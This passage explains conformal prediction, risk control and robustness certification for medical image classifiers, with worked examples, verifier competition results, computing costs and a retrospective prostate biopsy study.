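3. The developer sorts these n scores and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patch, the hospital runs the network once and keeps every type whose score is no higher than the threshold.

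With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every type with a probability of at least 0.15. A patch with 0.60 for normal mucosa, 0.25 for stroma and very little for anything else gets a set containing those two types.

Calibration takes 99 forward passes and a sort. After that, each new patch takes one pass, which the hospital would have run anyway. Certifying a single patch by randomized smoothing took 100,000 passes in the standard setting. The pathologist's time is the main expense in conformal prediction, since every calibration patch needs a correct label.

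### The rank argument

The proof of coverage adds the score of the new patch's true type to the 99 calibration scores. If the patches are exchangeable and the network was fixed beforehand, these 100 scores are exchangeable too. If no scores tie, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest and the set contains the true type. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds the 90th smallest and the set misses the true type. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly 90/100.

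For other values of n and α, the same argument gives a coverage of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1). This is never below 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only increase coverage.

The extra 1 in n + 1 accounts for the new patch, and it matters when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration patches and a 90% coverage target, the rule takes the tenth smallest score, which gives 91% coverage. Without the extra 1, it would take the ninth, which gives only 9/11, or 82%. With eight patches, the rule would need the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return all nine types every time. To exclude any type, the method needs at least nine calibration patches at α = 0.1 and at least 99 at α = 0.01.

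An equivalent form of the rule gives each candidate type a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the candidate's) / (n + 1).

The set keeps the types with p above α. If 4 of the 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the score for stroma, its p-value is 0.05 and stroma drops out. (Drug researchers use similar p-values to select compounds for testing.)

The argument works for any network, as long as the calibration patches played no part in building it. Developers can easily break this condition. In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) consider models that learned from paired medical images and text and need a few labelled images to adapt to a new task. With so few labels, developers may use the same images to adapt the model and calibrate the threshold. The adapted model then fits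 those images better than new ones, so the calibration scores are too low and coverage falls short of the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that even choosing between two finished models by their error on the calibration set voids the guarantee.

### Full conformal prediction

Setting labelled patches aside for calibration leaves fewer for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using every labelled patch for both, but it requires much more computation.

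For each candidate type, the developer adds the new patch to the training data with that type as its label, trains the network from scratch, and scores every patch, including the new one. The candidate stays in the set if the new patch's score is no higher than the threshold computed from the other patches' scores. When the candidate is the true type, the new patch has gone through the same training as the rest, so its score is exchangeable with theirs and the rank argument applies. The results for the wrong candidates don't affect coverage. The proof requires a training procedure whose result doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

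With nine tissue types, each new patch requires training the network nine times, so a laboratory that reads 10,000 patches would have to train it 90,000 times.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues make full conformal prediction practical by keeping the large network frozen and refitting only a final linear layer for each candidate. They replace the usual gradient descent with a formula that approximates its solution, and report that refitting then takes 150 times less computation than with the best existing methods. On nine medical tasks, including one on colon tissue, the prediction sets were up to 27% smaller than those from split conformal prediction with the same labelled images, with no loss of coverage. The method relies on the frozen network having already done most of the learning, so it doesn't make full conformal prediction practical for a network that has to learn everything from the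 hospital's own data.

### Coverage from one calibration set

The figure of 90/100 is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. For split conformal prediction, an exact formula gives how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another, provided the patches are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous.

Each calibration score has a percentile, which is the share of all future true-type scores that lie below it. These percentiles are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage the hospital gets from its calibration set is the percentile of the score it used as the threshold. With 99 patches, that is the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers, which follows the Beta(90, 10) distribution. In general, the k-th smallest of n follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

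Beta(90, 10) has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. With n = 999, the threshold is the 900th score, the standard deviation falls to about 1 percentage point, and the chance of coverage below 85% is around one in a million. Reducing the standard deviation tenfold takes a hundred times as many patches.

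This quantifies the objection by Kladny and colleagues to relying on an average. A clinic's 90% guarantee holds on average, but with 99 held-out patches, the actual coverage for its patients could plausibly be 84% or 95%.

The same distribution gives the higher threshold needed for the stronger guarantee, which holds for the calibration set in use with confidence 1 − δ. With 99 patches, 95% confidence requires the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises average coverage to 95% and makes the prediction sets larger. With 999 patches, it requires roughly the 915th score instead of the 900th, and average coverage rises only to about 91.5%. The average guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but the stronger guarantee enlarges the prediction sets less when the calibration set is larger.

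Full conformal prediction has no comparable guarantee that holds for all scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which coverage is 0% for about a fraction α of training sets and 100% for the rest. With α = 0.1, average coverage is still about 90%, but a hospital with one of the bad training sets would miss the true type every time. They designed this score to be degenerate, and the scores people use in practice may well behave better.

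### Choosing the score

Coverage holds for any score, including a useless one. The score determines how large the sets are and which patches get the large ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues call choosing it the most important decision in applying the method.

The simple probability score can produce an empty set when the network is least certain. If the network spreads its probability evenly over the nine types, each gets 0.11, so none reaches a cut-off of 0.15. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also tested an alternative called adaptive prediction sets. This method ranks the types from most to least probable and scores each type by the running total of probability down to that type. A patch with evenly spread probabilities then tends to get a large set. A regularized version adds a penalty that discourages very large sets.

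If a model predicts a number, the set becomes an interval. Suppose a network estimates the diameter of a lesion in millimetres. Three common scores give differently shaped intervals:

- **Residual:** the score is the absolute error. If the threshold is 4 mm, every lesion gets its estimate plus or minus 4 mm, however easy or hard it was to measure.
- **Scaled residual:** the score is the absolute error divided by a predicted error for that image. With a threshold of 2, an image with a predicted error of 1 mm gets plus or minus 2 mm, and one with a predicted error of 4 mm gets plus or minus 8 mm.
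- **Quantile score:** the model predicts a lower and an upper limit, and the score is the distance by which the true value falls outside them, with a negative sign if it falls inside. Calibration moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount. The interval need not be symmetric around an estimate.

All three scores have the same average coverage. The residual score is likely to cover easy lesions too often and hard ones too rarely. The other two reduce this imbalance if their predictions of the error or the limits are good.

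### Calibrating each group separately

A better score may even out coverage between groups but doesn't guarantee it. Mondrian conformal prediction guarantees coverage within each group, provided the developer defines the groups in advance. The developer sorts the calibration patches into these groups and computes a separate threshold for each group. Patches within a group are still exchangeable, so the rank argument applies to each group.

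The groups can depend on the input, the label or both. If they depend on the label, the hospital doesn't know which group a new patch belongs to, so it tests each candidate type separately. It compares the score for "stroma" with the scores of calibration patches whose true type is stroma, the score for "mucosa" with those of the mucosa patches, and so on. Each of the nine types then has its own 90% guarantee.

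This also protects against a change in the mix of tissue types at a new clinic, because if coverage is at least 90% for every type, it is at least 90% for any mix of them. Other kinds of shift need different methods, such as reweighting the calibration scores or updating the threshold as new data arrive.

Calibrating each type separately requires more labelled examples, because each threshold now depends only on the examples in its own group. Suppose the 99 calibration patches divide equally among the nine types, with 11 each. The threshold for each type is then the highest of its 11 scores, and coverage follows Beta(11, 1), with a standard deviation of almost 8 points. To bring the standard deviation back to 3 points for every type, the hospital needs 99 patches per type, or 891 in total. If a type has fewer than nine calibration patches at α = 0.1, every prediction set includes it.

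The hypothetical skin clinic with uneven coverage could use the same approach. If 1,000 calibration images include 50 from black patients and the rest from white patients, separate thresholds guarantee at least 90% coverage on average for each group. But coverage varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for black patients and 1 point for white patients. The clinic can reduce this difference only by collecting more images from black patients.

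Combining attributes also multiplies the number of groups. Nine tissue types on four scanners make 36 groups, and 99 patches in each would require 3,564 labels. The developer must choose the groups without looking at the calibration scores, because a choice based on the scores could make those in a group unrepresentative.

### Why coverage for each individual is out of reach

An individual guarantee for every patient is impossible when inputs are continuous, so dividing patients into ever finer groups cannot provide one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this impossibility result to Vovk, Lei and Wasserman.

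Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof that compares two nearly identical distributions of patches. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for each individual patch under every possible distribution. The argument works for any patch x and any tissue type, such as lymphocytes. The first distribution is the real one. The second is the same except that one patch in a billion is an exact copy of x whose true type is lymphocytes. With continuous inputs, an exact copy of x essentially never appears any other way, so under the second distribution the true type of x is always lymphocytes. The method must therefore include lymphocytes in the set for x at least 90% of the time.

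But there is at least a 99.9999% chance that 1,000 calibration patches from the second world contain no copy of x. When they contain none, they look exactly like calibration patches from the first world, so in the first world the method must include lymphocytes in the set for x almost as often. Replacing one in a billion with smaller and smaller numbers shrinks the difference to zero. The same argument works for any patch and any type, so the method must include each type in the set for each patch at least 90% of the time. If the method predicts a number instead of a type, its interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

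The method has to give useless answers even for simple, smooth distributions. The theorem applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, because the data cannot rule out the second world. Digital images are not strictly continuous, since each pixel has a finite number of possible values, but this makes little difference in practice because two scans almost never agree in every pixel.

A natural compromise is to guarantee 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to do this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5% coverage. Even if all the misses fell within a single group of 5%, the miss rate in that group would be 0.5/5, or 10%. For numerical predictions, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average interval length that is close to what the crude method achieves with a well-chosen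 score, so no method can do much better.

A hospital can still guarantee coverage for groups named in advance, or for neighbourhoods of similar inputs large enough to contain plenty of calibration examples. It can also assume more about the data, for instance that similar patches have similar distributions of labels, but then the guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. The practical choice for most clinics is probably a short list of groups that they have medical or ethical reasons to care about, with enough labels for each.

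### Controlling other kinds of error

Coverage counts only whether the prediction set contains the truth, so all errors count equally. When a model outlines a tumour, a pathologist cares more about how much of the tumour it missed than about whether it missed any. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from coverage to the average of any bounded loss that never increases as the output becomes more cautious.

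Suppose the network gives each pixel a probability of being tumour, and the software marks every pixel with a probability of at least 1 − λ. A larger λ marks more pixels. Let the loss for an image be the share of its tumour pixels that the software missed, which is between 0 and 1. As λ grows the loss can only fall, and at λ = 1 the software marks everything and misses nothing. Write R̂(λ) for the average loss on the n calibration images. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state the rule as choosing the smallest λ for which

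(n / (n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The second term treats the new image as if it had the worst possible outcome.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the rule becomes

R̂(λ) ≤ (0.05 × 1,001 − 1) / 1,000 = 0.04905.

The developer therefore chooses the lowest λ at which the software misses, on average, no more than 4.905% of the tumour in the calibration images. The correction for having a finite number of calibration images is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

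The proof resembles the rank argument. If the developer could also see the true outline for the new image, they could choose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all 1,001 images is at most 5%. Since the images are exchangeable, each has the same expected loss at that λ, so the new image's expected loss is at most 5%. The actual rule uses the largest possible loss for the new image, so it never gives a smaller λ than this. A larger λ cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most 5%.

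If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the true type and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. For 1,000 patches and α = 0.05, it allows 49 misses, which is equivalent to setting the threshold at the 951st smallest score. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also applies this kind of control to the false negative rate and to a score for the overlap between predicted and correct text.

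An average loss of 5% could mean that the software misses 5% of every tumour, which a surgeon could perhaps allow for with a wider margin, or that it outlines 95% of the tumours perfectly and misses the other 5% completely. A hospital that fears complete misses should define the loss differently, for example as 1 whenever the software finds less than half of a tumour.

Zargarbashi and colleagues use risk control to certify models against adversaries with less computation. They replace the many model runs that randomized smoothing needs with a quick check, and tune it so that it seldom approves an input whose answer an adversary has changed. The guarantee then holds on average over future inputs instead of being proved for each one.

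The rule fails for losses that can rise again as λ grows. One example is the share of marked pixels that are healthy, which can rise or fall as the software marks more. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such cases. One of its results is a way to correct numerical predictions so that their average in each of several groups approximately matches the true average. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/(n + 1) and is larger for rare groups. It may also be possible to improve the standard rule. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) presents a way to improve any valid rule under the same assumptions.

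### Risk control with a stated confidence

The guarantee of conformal risk control, like that of ordinary conformal prediction, holds only on average over calibration sets. Two other methods, risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test, bound the risk for the calibration set in use with confidence 1 − δ, so Kladny and colleagues exempt them from their criticism. Both methods need data drawn independently from one distribution.

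Risk-controlling prediction sets replace the average loss R̂(λ) with an upper confidence bound, such as Hoeffding's or Clopper and Pearson's. The developer starts from the most cautious λ and lowers it as long as the bound stays below α. Testing many values of λ would normally require a correction to δ, but none is needed here because the true risk can only rise as λ falls. The developer makes a false claim only if the bound fails at the one point where the true risk reaches α.

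With 1,000 images, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is 3.9 percentage points. The software may therefore miss an average of no more than about 1.1% of the tumour in the calibration images, compared with 4.9% under conformal risk control. Bounds that account for how much the losses vary can reduce this gap.

Learn then Test doesn't need a loss that falls steadily, and it can handle several settings at once, such as a threshold for marking pixels and a minimum size for reporting a tumour. It treats the problem as a series of hypothesis tests:

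1. The developer lists the combinations of settings to consider before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each combination, the developer tests the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α, and computes a p-value from the calibration losses.
3. The developer corrects for the number of tests, most simply by dividing δ by the number of combinations.
4. Every combination whose hypothesis the test rejects is safe to use, and the developer may choose the most useful one.

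With probability at least 1 − δ, every combination that passes has a risk of at most α, so the developer can choose any of them without further correction. If no combination passes, the developer has no guarantee and must collect more data, improve the model or accept a higher α.

The three methods are easiest to compare when the loss is whether a prediction set misses the true type. The table gives the number of misses each method allows among 1,000 calibration patches at α = 0.05, using exact binomial bounds and δ = 0.05 where the method has a δ.

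| Method | Misses allowed | The miss rate is at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 49 | On average over calibration sets |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | 38 | For this calibration set, with 95% confidence |
| Learn then Test, 100 combinations | 28 | For this calibration set and every combination that passes, with 95% confidence |

The limit of 28 misses comes from the simple correction, which tests each combination at δ = 0.0005. If the developer can rank the combinations beforehand from safest to riskiest, testing them in that order at the full δ and stopping at the first failure is also valid. The limit is then 38 misses per test, as with risk-controlling prediction sets, but a poor ranking can end the search before it reaches the useful combinations.

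## Computing benchmarks: what each kind of certificate costs

A hospital can't tell from the number of forward passes alone how long a certificate will take to compute or whether the computation will fit in its machine's memory.

### Deterministic proofs under a time limit

For deterministic proofs, the most comparable measurements come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which research groups run their verifiers on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a round with seven tools and 25 collections of problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool had to either prove the property or find an input that violated it. The time limits in each collection totalled at most six hours. Teams chose among cloud machines of equal cost, and the winner used one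 with a 24 GB graphics card. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on each layer and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems on the main track (95%), with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. But 1,080 of the problems came from a single collection of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. All 124 unsolved problems concerned image classifiers.

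| Collection | Networks | Average time allowed per problem | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLU units, 5 inputs | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, images of 32 × 32 pixels | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters, images of 32 × 32 pixels | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| Reduced YOLO (object detection) | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At most 5 minutes | 61 of 72 |
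| VGG16 | 138 million parameters, images of 224 × 224 pixels | At most 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The 2017 Reluplex tests used ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks, and some of the tests ran out of time. In 2025, three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, taking no more than two minutes per problem.

The results for larger networks depend heavily on the property being verified. VGG16 has about 40 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-100 networks, yet the winner solved every problem on it. Those problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, and a proof about one pixel has to cover far fewer possibilities. The CIFAR-100 problems were harder than average because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, had removed the images that a simple bound could verify, so the 65% success rate does not apply to ordinary images. For the object detector, the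 same team replaced most of the original YOLO network with a much smaller one, and the property required only that at least one box still identify the object. The team's vision transformers had just two or three layers.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In one collection, all 50 properties were false, with counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks would miss them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, though its own team had proposed the collection. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the properties as proved, and a tool called CORA reported 18. Both received points for these results under the strict scoring rule, which required a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers reran it. Rounding differs between machines, so the organisers also scored the competition with a tolerance of one in a million, which added 12 wrong answers to NeuralSAT's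 count and 18 to CORA's. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule.

Another entrant, SobolBox, declares a property true when a search from sampled inputs finds no violation. With the tolerance applied, the organisers counted 437 of its 1,494 answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Many of the properties were about networks with only 30 inputs, so a sampling search was a poor substitute for a proof about every input even in fairly low dimension.

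NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can give either kind of guarantee. It normally computes a region that contains every possible output, but its conformal mode, for larger networks, gives only probabilistic guarantees. On CIFAR-100, NNV classified 190 of the 200 properties as true and found no counterexamples, whereas the winner found counterexamples to 29. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers count as wrong, and its score on this collection falls from the highest to zero.

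Kaulen and colleagues don't say which mode produced those answers, but it seems to have been the conformal mode. A probabilistic guarantee can be valid for an image that has an adversarial example, but the competition counts such an answer as an error.

These figures may soon be out of date, because the next round of VNN-COMP is scheduled for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

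### Certifying every pixel of a segmentation

A segmentation network labels each pixel, for example as lung or background, so a certificate has to cover hundreds of thousands of answers at once. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, a group that includes NNV's developers, applied conformal prediction to this problem. Their method works on one image at a time:

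1. The user chooses a set of disturbances, such as darkening a few thousand bright pixels by varying amounts, and a distribution over that set.
2. The software runs the network on 4,000 random disturbances. It compresses the outputs to their main directions of variation and builds the smallest convex region that contains them.
3. It runs the network on 8,000 fresh disturbances. For each one, it finds the nearest point in the region and records the largest scaled error across all the outputs.
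4. It takes the second largest of these 8,000 numbers and enlarges the region accordingly.
5. It marks a pixel as robust if the pixel's original label keeps the highest score throughout the enlarged region. If the possible scores of different labels overlap, it marks the pixel as unknown.

The street-scene network in the study outputs 8.3 million scores per image. Bounding each score separately would require dividing δ by 8.3 million. Recording only the largest error avoids this, because each draw then gives a single number. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random disturbances leave every robust pixel with its original label. The formula for clean trials would require 5,807 draws for the same percentages, and allowing one exception raises this to about 8,000.

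| Images | Parameters | Calibration draws | Disturbances covered | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays, 512 × 512 pixels | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans, 304 × 304 pixels | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| CamVid street scenes, 720 × 960 pixels | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| Cityscapes street scenes, 1,024 × 2,048 pixels | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

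For Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues used a simpler version that puts a box around the outputs instead of a convex region. It is fast because it uses a box and because the weaker guarantee needs far fewer draws.

Hashemi and colleagues ran the experiments on a machine with 48 GB of graphics memory, 512 GB of RAM and 112 processors. α,β-CROWN and NNV's deterministic analysis both ran out of memory there on the lung, retinal and CamVid networks, which they attribute to the size of the networks and of the disturbances. Since α,β-CROWN had handled some properties of the much larger VGG16, the disturbances and the number of outputs probably mattered more than the parameter count. Only a statistical guarantee was available in these cases, and it still took a lot of computing time. At 5.6 minutes per image, one such machine can certify about 257 lung X-rays a day, and the 200 CamVid test images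 take about 61 hours for a single type and size of disturbance.

Hashemi and colleagues also checked how cautious the method was by applying a million random disturbances to one CamVid image. About three in a million fell outside the guaranteed ranges, although the guarantee allowed one in a thousand. The observed ranges were 53% as wide as the guaranteed ones, so some pixels marked as unknown may be stable in practice.

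On Cityscapes, the conformal method left less than 0.1% of pixels uncertified at every setting, compared with between 5% and 39% in published results for two smoothing methods on the same type of network. Much of this gap probably comes from the difference in guarantees. The smoothing certificates cover every change within the radius, while the conformal guarantee covers only 99% of random changes and can leave out the one an adversary would choose.

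### How long smoothing takes

Suppose a graphics card runs the tissue classifier on 1,000 patches a second. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 draws then takes 100 seconds per patch, or more than eleven days for 10,000 patches. With 50,000 draws, it takes 50 seconds per patch. The competition allowed 100 seconds for a deterministic proof about a CIFAR-100 image, so smoothing has no obvious speed advantage for networks that a verifier can handle.

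Larger outputs make each draw slower. Hashemi and colleagues needed 18.3 minutes for 12,000 draws and the associated calculations on a CamVid image. At that rate, 100,000 draws would take about two and a half hours.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a laboratory can shorten the wait by spreading the draws over any number of graphics cards, because the draws are independent. Ten cards would certify the 10,000 patches in a little over a day, though the total computation would stay the same. Each card needs only enough memory to hold the network. Methods that propagate bounds through the layers may need just one pass, but that pass takes much more time and memory.

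Adaptive sampling reduces the computation itself by stopping early on easy patches. It works well if the hospital needs to know only whether a patch is robust to a fixed radius. Take a radius of 0.14 and noise of σ = 0.5. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) gives the required radius as soon as the winning type's vote share is above 61%. After guessing the winning type from a separate sample, the hospital could proceed in two stages:

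1. It draws 16 noisy copies and certifies the patch if all 16 get the expected answer. If the true vote share were 61% or less, this would happen less than 0.05% of the time.
2. If any copy gets a different answer, it draws a fresh sample of 100,000 and applies the usual test with an error of 0.05%.

The total error is at most the standard 0.1%. If 70% of patches pass at the first stage, the average number of draws per patch falls from 100,000 to about 30,000. The hospital must fix both stages in advance. The saving disappears for patches with a vote share near 61%. A patch that passes at the first stage is certified only for the required radius, even if a much larger one could be certified.

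### Certificates from one pass

For some networks, computing a certificate takes a single ordinary pass. During training, the developer limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the gap between any two tissue types' scores can change by at most 2 for each unit of change in the patch. If "normal colon mucosa" leads every other type by at least 0.6, no change to the patch smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer.

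This certificate applies to the network itself and is deterministic, so it needs no random draws. But a hospital can't add it to a network it has already bought unless that network's constant is small enough. Cullen and colleagues report that such methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but work with fewer network designs and often certify smaller radii.

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues give most of this speed without a special network. The developer first runs full randomized smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images and notes which ones smoothing fails to certify. The proxy adds noise to an image once, runs the network and accepts the image if the score is above a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using conformal risk control, so that the proxy rarely accepts images that smoothing couldn't certify.

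Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the computation each kind of certificate needs on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. They allowed a false approval rate of up to 5%. For smoothing and the proxy, they used a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5. They took the result for a Lipschitz-based network from earlier work.

| Method | Passes per image | Certified images | Certified and correctly classified | What the guarantee covers |
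|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% | 56.1% | Every change within the radius, for each certified image |
| Lipschitz-based network (2023) | 1 | Not given | 35.0% | Every change within the radius, for each certified image |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% | 48.5% | At most 5% false approvals on average |
| Proxy, with smoothing for rejected images | 829 on average | 72.4% | Not given | At most 5% false approvals on average |

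The proxy uses one pass to decide whether to approve an image and 50 more to find the label by majority vote, so it takes 39 times fewer passes in total than smoothing. Using the same noisy copy for both the label and the approval reduces the total to one pass, but the guarantee then applies to a randomized prediction. Smoothing needs only 2,000 passes here, instead of 100,000, because the radius is small. Of these, 1,950 go towards the certificate, which limits the certified radius to about 1.35 at this noise level.

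LipNeXt-2B, a 2026 network that Zargarbashi and colleagues also quote, improves on the Lipschitz result. It certifies and correctly classifies 41.2% of images at the same radius. The proxy's 48.5% is higher, but its guarantee is weaker. It allows false approvals, in which the proxy approves an image even though an adversary has changed its label, for up to 5% of all images. Because the proxy approves only 56% of images, nearly 9% of the approved images could be wrong in this way. In the experiment, false approvals made up 2.3% of all images.

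The proxy also becomes much less useful as the radius grows. To protect against an adversary, the developer has to calibrate at a stricter level than 5%, namely

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ),

where r is the radius. With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The allowance that conformal risk control makes for the new image is already 1/501, or 0.2%, when there are 500 calibration images. At a radius of 0.75 the rule therefore can't be met by any threshold that approves images. At 0.5 the proxy approves 29% of images, compared with 55% for smoothing.

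More computation during calibration partly solves this. The developer can set the threshold using thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image instead of one, and estimate the worst-case risk directly. For a vision transformer at a radius of 0.5, using 20,000 copies per calibration image raised the share of approved images from 38% to 50%. At a radius of 0.75, where no approvals had been possible, the proxy approved 39%. The decision on a new image still takes only one pass.

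Calibration requires smoothing 500 images once, with 2,000 passes each, for a total of a million passes. The standard proxy then saves 1,949 passes per image, so it offsets the calibration passes after about 513 images. If the incoming images change, the developer needs to calibrate again, but this requires no new labels. The guarantee also depends on drawing fresh noise for every image, which an adversary must not be able to predict.

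Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy to audit large datasets, monitor robustness or decide when to run a more expensive certificate. These uses can tolerate a known share of errors. If a tissue classifier's approved answers were used for treatment without further review, an error rate guaranteed only on average over all patients would be much harder to accept.

### Comparing the costs

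Researchers have rarely compared these methods with each other. Cullen and colleagues argue that papers usually mention the hardware and perhaps the total running time, but give too little information for a user to choose between methods. They want researchers to report memory, running time and how far the work can be parallelised. They cite VNN-COMP as evidence that fair comparisons are possible, but note that it leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-based methods.

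The ImageNet comparison covers both of those, but it counts passes rather than measuring time or memory, and a pass through LipNeXt-2B may not take the same amount of either as a pass through ResNet-50. The count also excludes the special training that smoothing and Lipschitz-based certificates rely on. The CIFAR-100 networks in the competition were also trained with a bounding method that makes later proofs easier.

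Conformal prediction also needs labels. If a pathologist takes a minute to label each calibration patch, 1,000 patches take nearly 17 hours.

The table below gives the approximate computation each certificate requires for each new input. "Scores" means the user must be able to see the network's scores as well as its final answer.

| Method | Guarantee | Access needed | Passes per input | Labelled data needed after training |
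|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic verifier | No permitted change alters the answer | Weights | No fixed number; up to 100 seconds per CIFAR-100 problem in the 2025 competition | None |
| Lipschitz-based certificate | No change within the radius alters the answer | Scores and a proven limit on how fast they change, usually from special training | 1 | None |
| Noise bound | At most 1% of random disturbances alter the answer, with 95% confidence | Answers | 299 if none fail | None |
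| Conformal segmentation analysis | At least 99.9% of random disturbances leave all robust pixels unchanged, with 99.7% confidence | Scores | 12,000 | None |
| Randomized smoothing | No change within the radius alters the smoothed answer, with 99.9% confidence | Answers | 2,000 to 100,000 | None |
| Proxy certificate | At most 5% false approvals on average | Scores | 1 to 51 | None, but 200 to 500 unlabelled images |
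| Split conformal prediction | The set contains the true answer in at least 90% of cases on average | Scores | 1 | At least 9 examples; about 1,000 for stable coverage |
| Conformal risk control | The average loss stays below a chosen limit | Scores | 1 | Often hundreds of examples, depending on the limit |

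## Retrospective studies in medical imaging

In a retrospective study, researchers run a method on scans or slides that hospitals have already collected and doctors have already labelled. They usually split the images at random, calibrate on one part and measure coverage on the rest. A random split makes the two parts exchangeable or nearly exchangeable, so a correct method should reach its target coverage on average. The researchers mainly learn how large the prediction sets have to be and which patients the errors affect.

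### Prostate biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) used slides from a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 in Stockholm. They trained a system to tell cancer from benign tissue on 6,951 biopsies, calibrated it on 837 biopsies from other men, and tested it on 794 more. They set separate thresholds for benign tissue and cancer, each with a coverage target of 99.9%.

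Without conformal prediction, the system gave one answer for every biopsy and got 14 wrong, including 10 missed cancers. With conformal prediction, the same system got one wrong, a cancer that it called benign. It made fewer errors because it returned both answers for 175 doubtful biopsies (22%), which a pathologist would then have to read. Across all biopsies, the average set contained 1.22 answers.

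A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 calibration examples per class, but Olsson and colleagues had only 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. With so few, the standard rule would have given every biopsy both answers, benign and cancer. Olsson and colleagues describe a p-value without the extra 1 for the new biopsy, which excludes an answer when the new biopsy fits that class worse than every calibration biopsy in it. By the rank argument, this limits the average error rate to 1/472 (0.21%) for benign tissue and 1/367 (0.27%) for cancer. There were no errors in 440 benign biopsies and one in 354 cancers (0.28%), about what these limits predict. Even if the 794 biopsies were independent, one error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.6% at 95% confidence.

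Grading the cancers was much harder. Pathologists grade prostate cancer from 1 to 5, and the system on its own disagreed with the reference pathologist on 117 of the 354 cancers (33%). With an 80% target, the prediction sets omitted the reference grade for 69 cancers (19%), but only 132 cancers received a single correct grade, compared with 237 when the system had to choose one. With a 67% target, the error rate for grade 1 rose from 15% to 28%, because the system was already good at recognising that grade and the lower target allowed more sets to omit it.

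Pathologists also disagree with each other about these grades. When 23 specialists independently graded 87 biopsies, the sets with an 80% target contained 83% of their individual votes. Sets with more than one grade typically had two, so a set of two may fairly describe what experts know about a biopsy's grade.

### Other scanners, laboratories and tissue

Olsson and colleagues also had images of the same 449 slides from two scanners. They trained the system on images from one scanner and tested it on images from the other, so only the scanner changed. The error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every level they checked. The guarantee held when the training and test images of these slides came from the same scanner, so the mix of diagnoses can't explain the failure.

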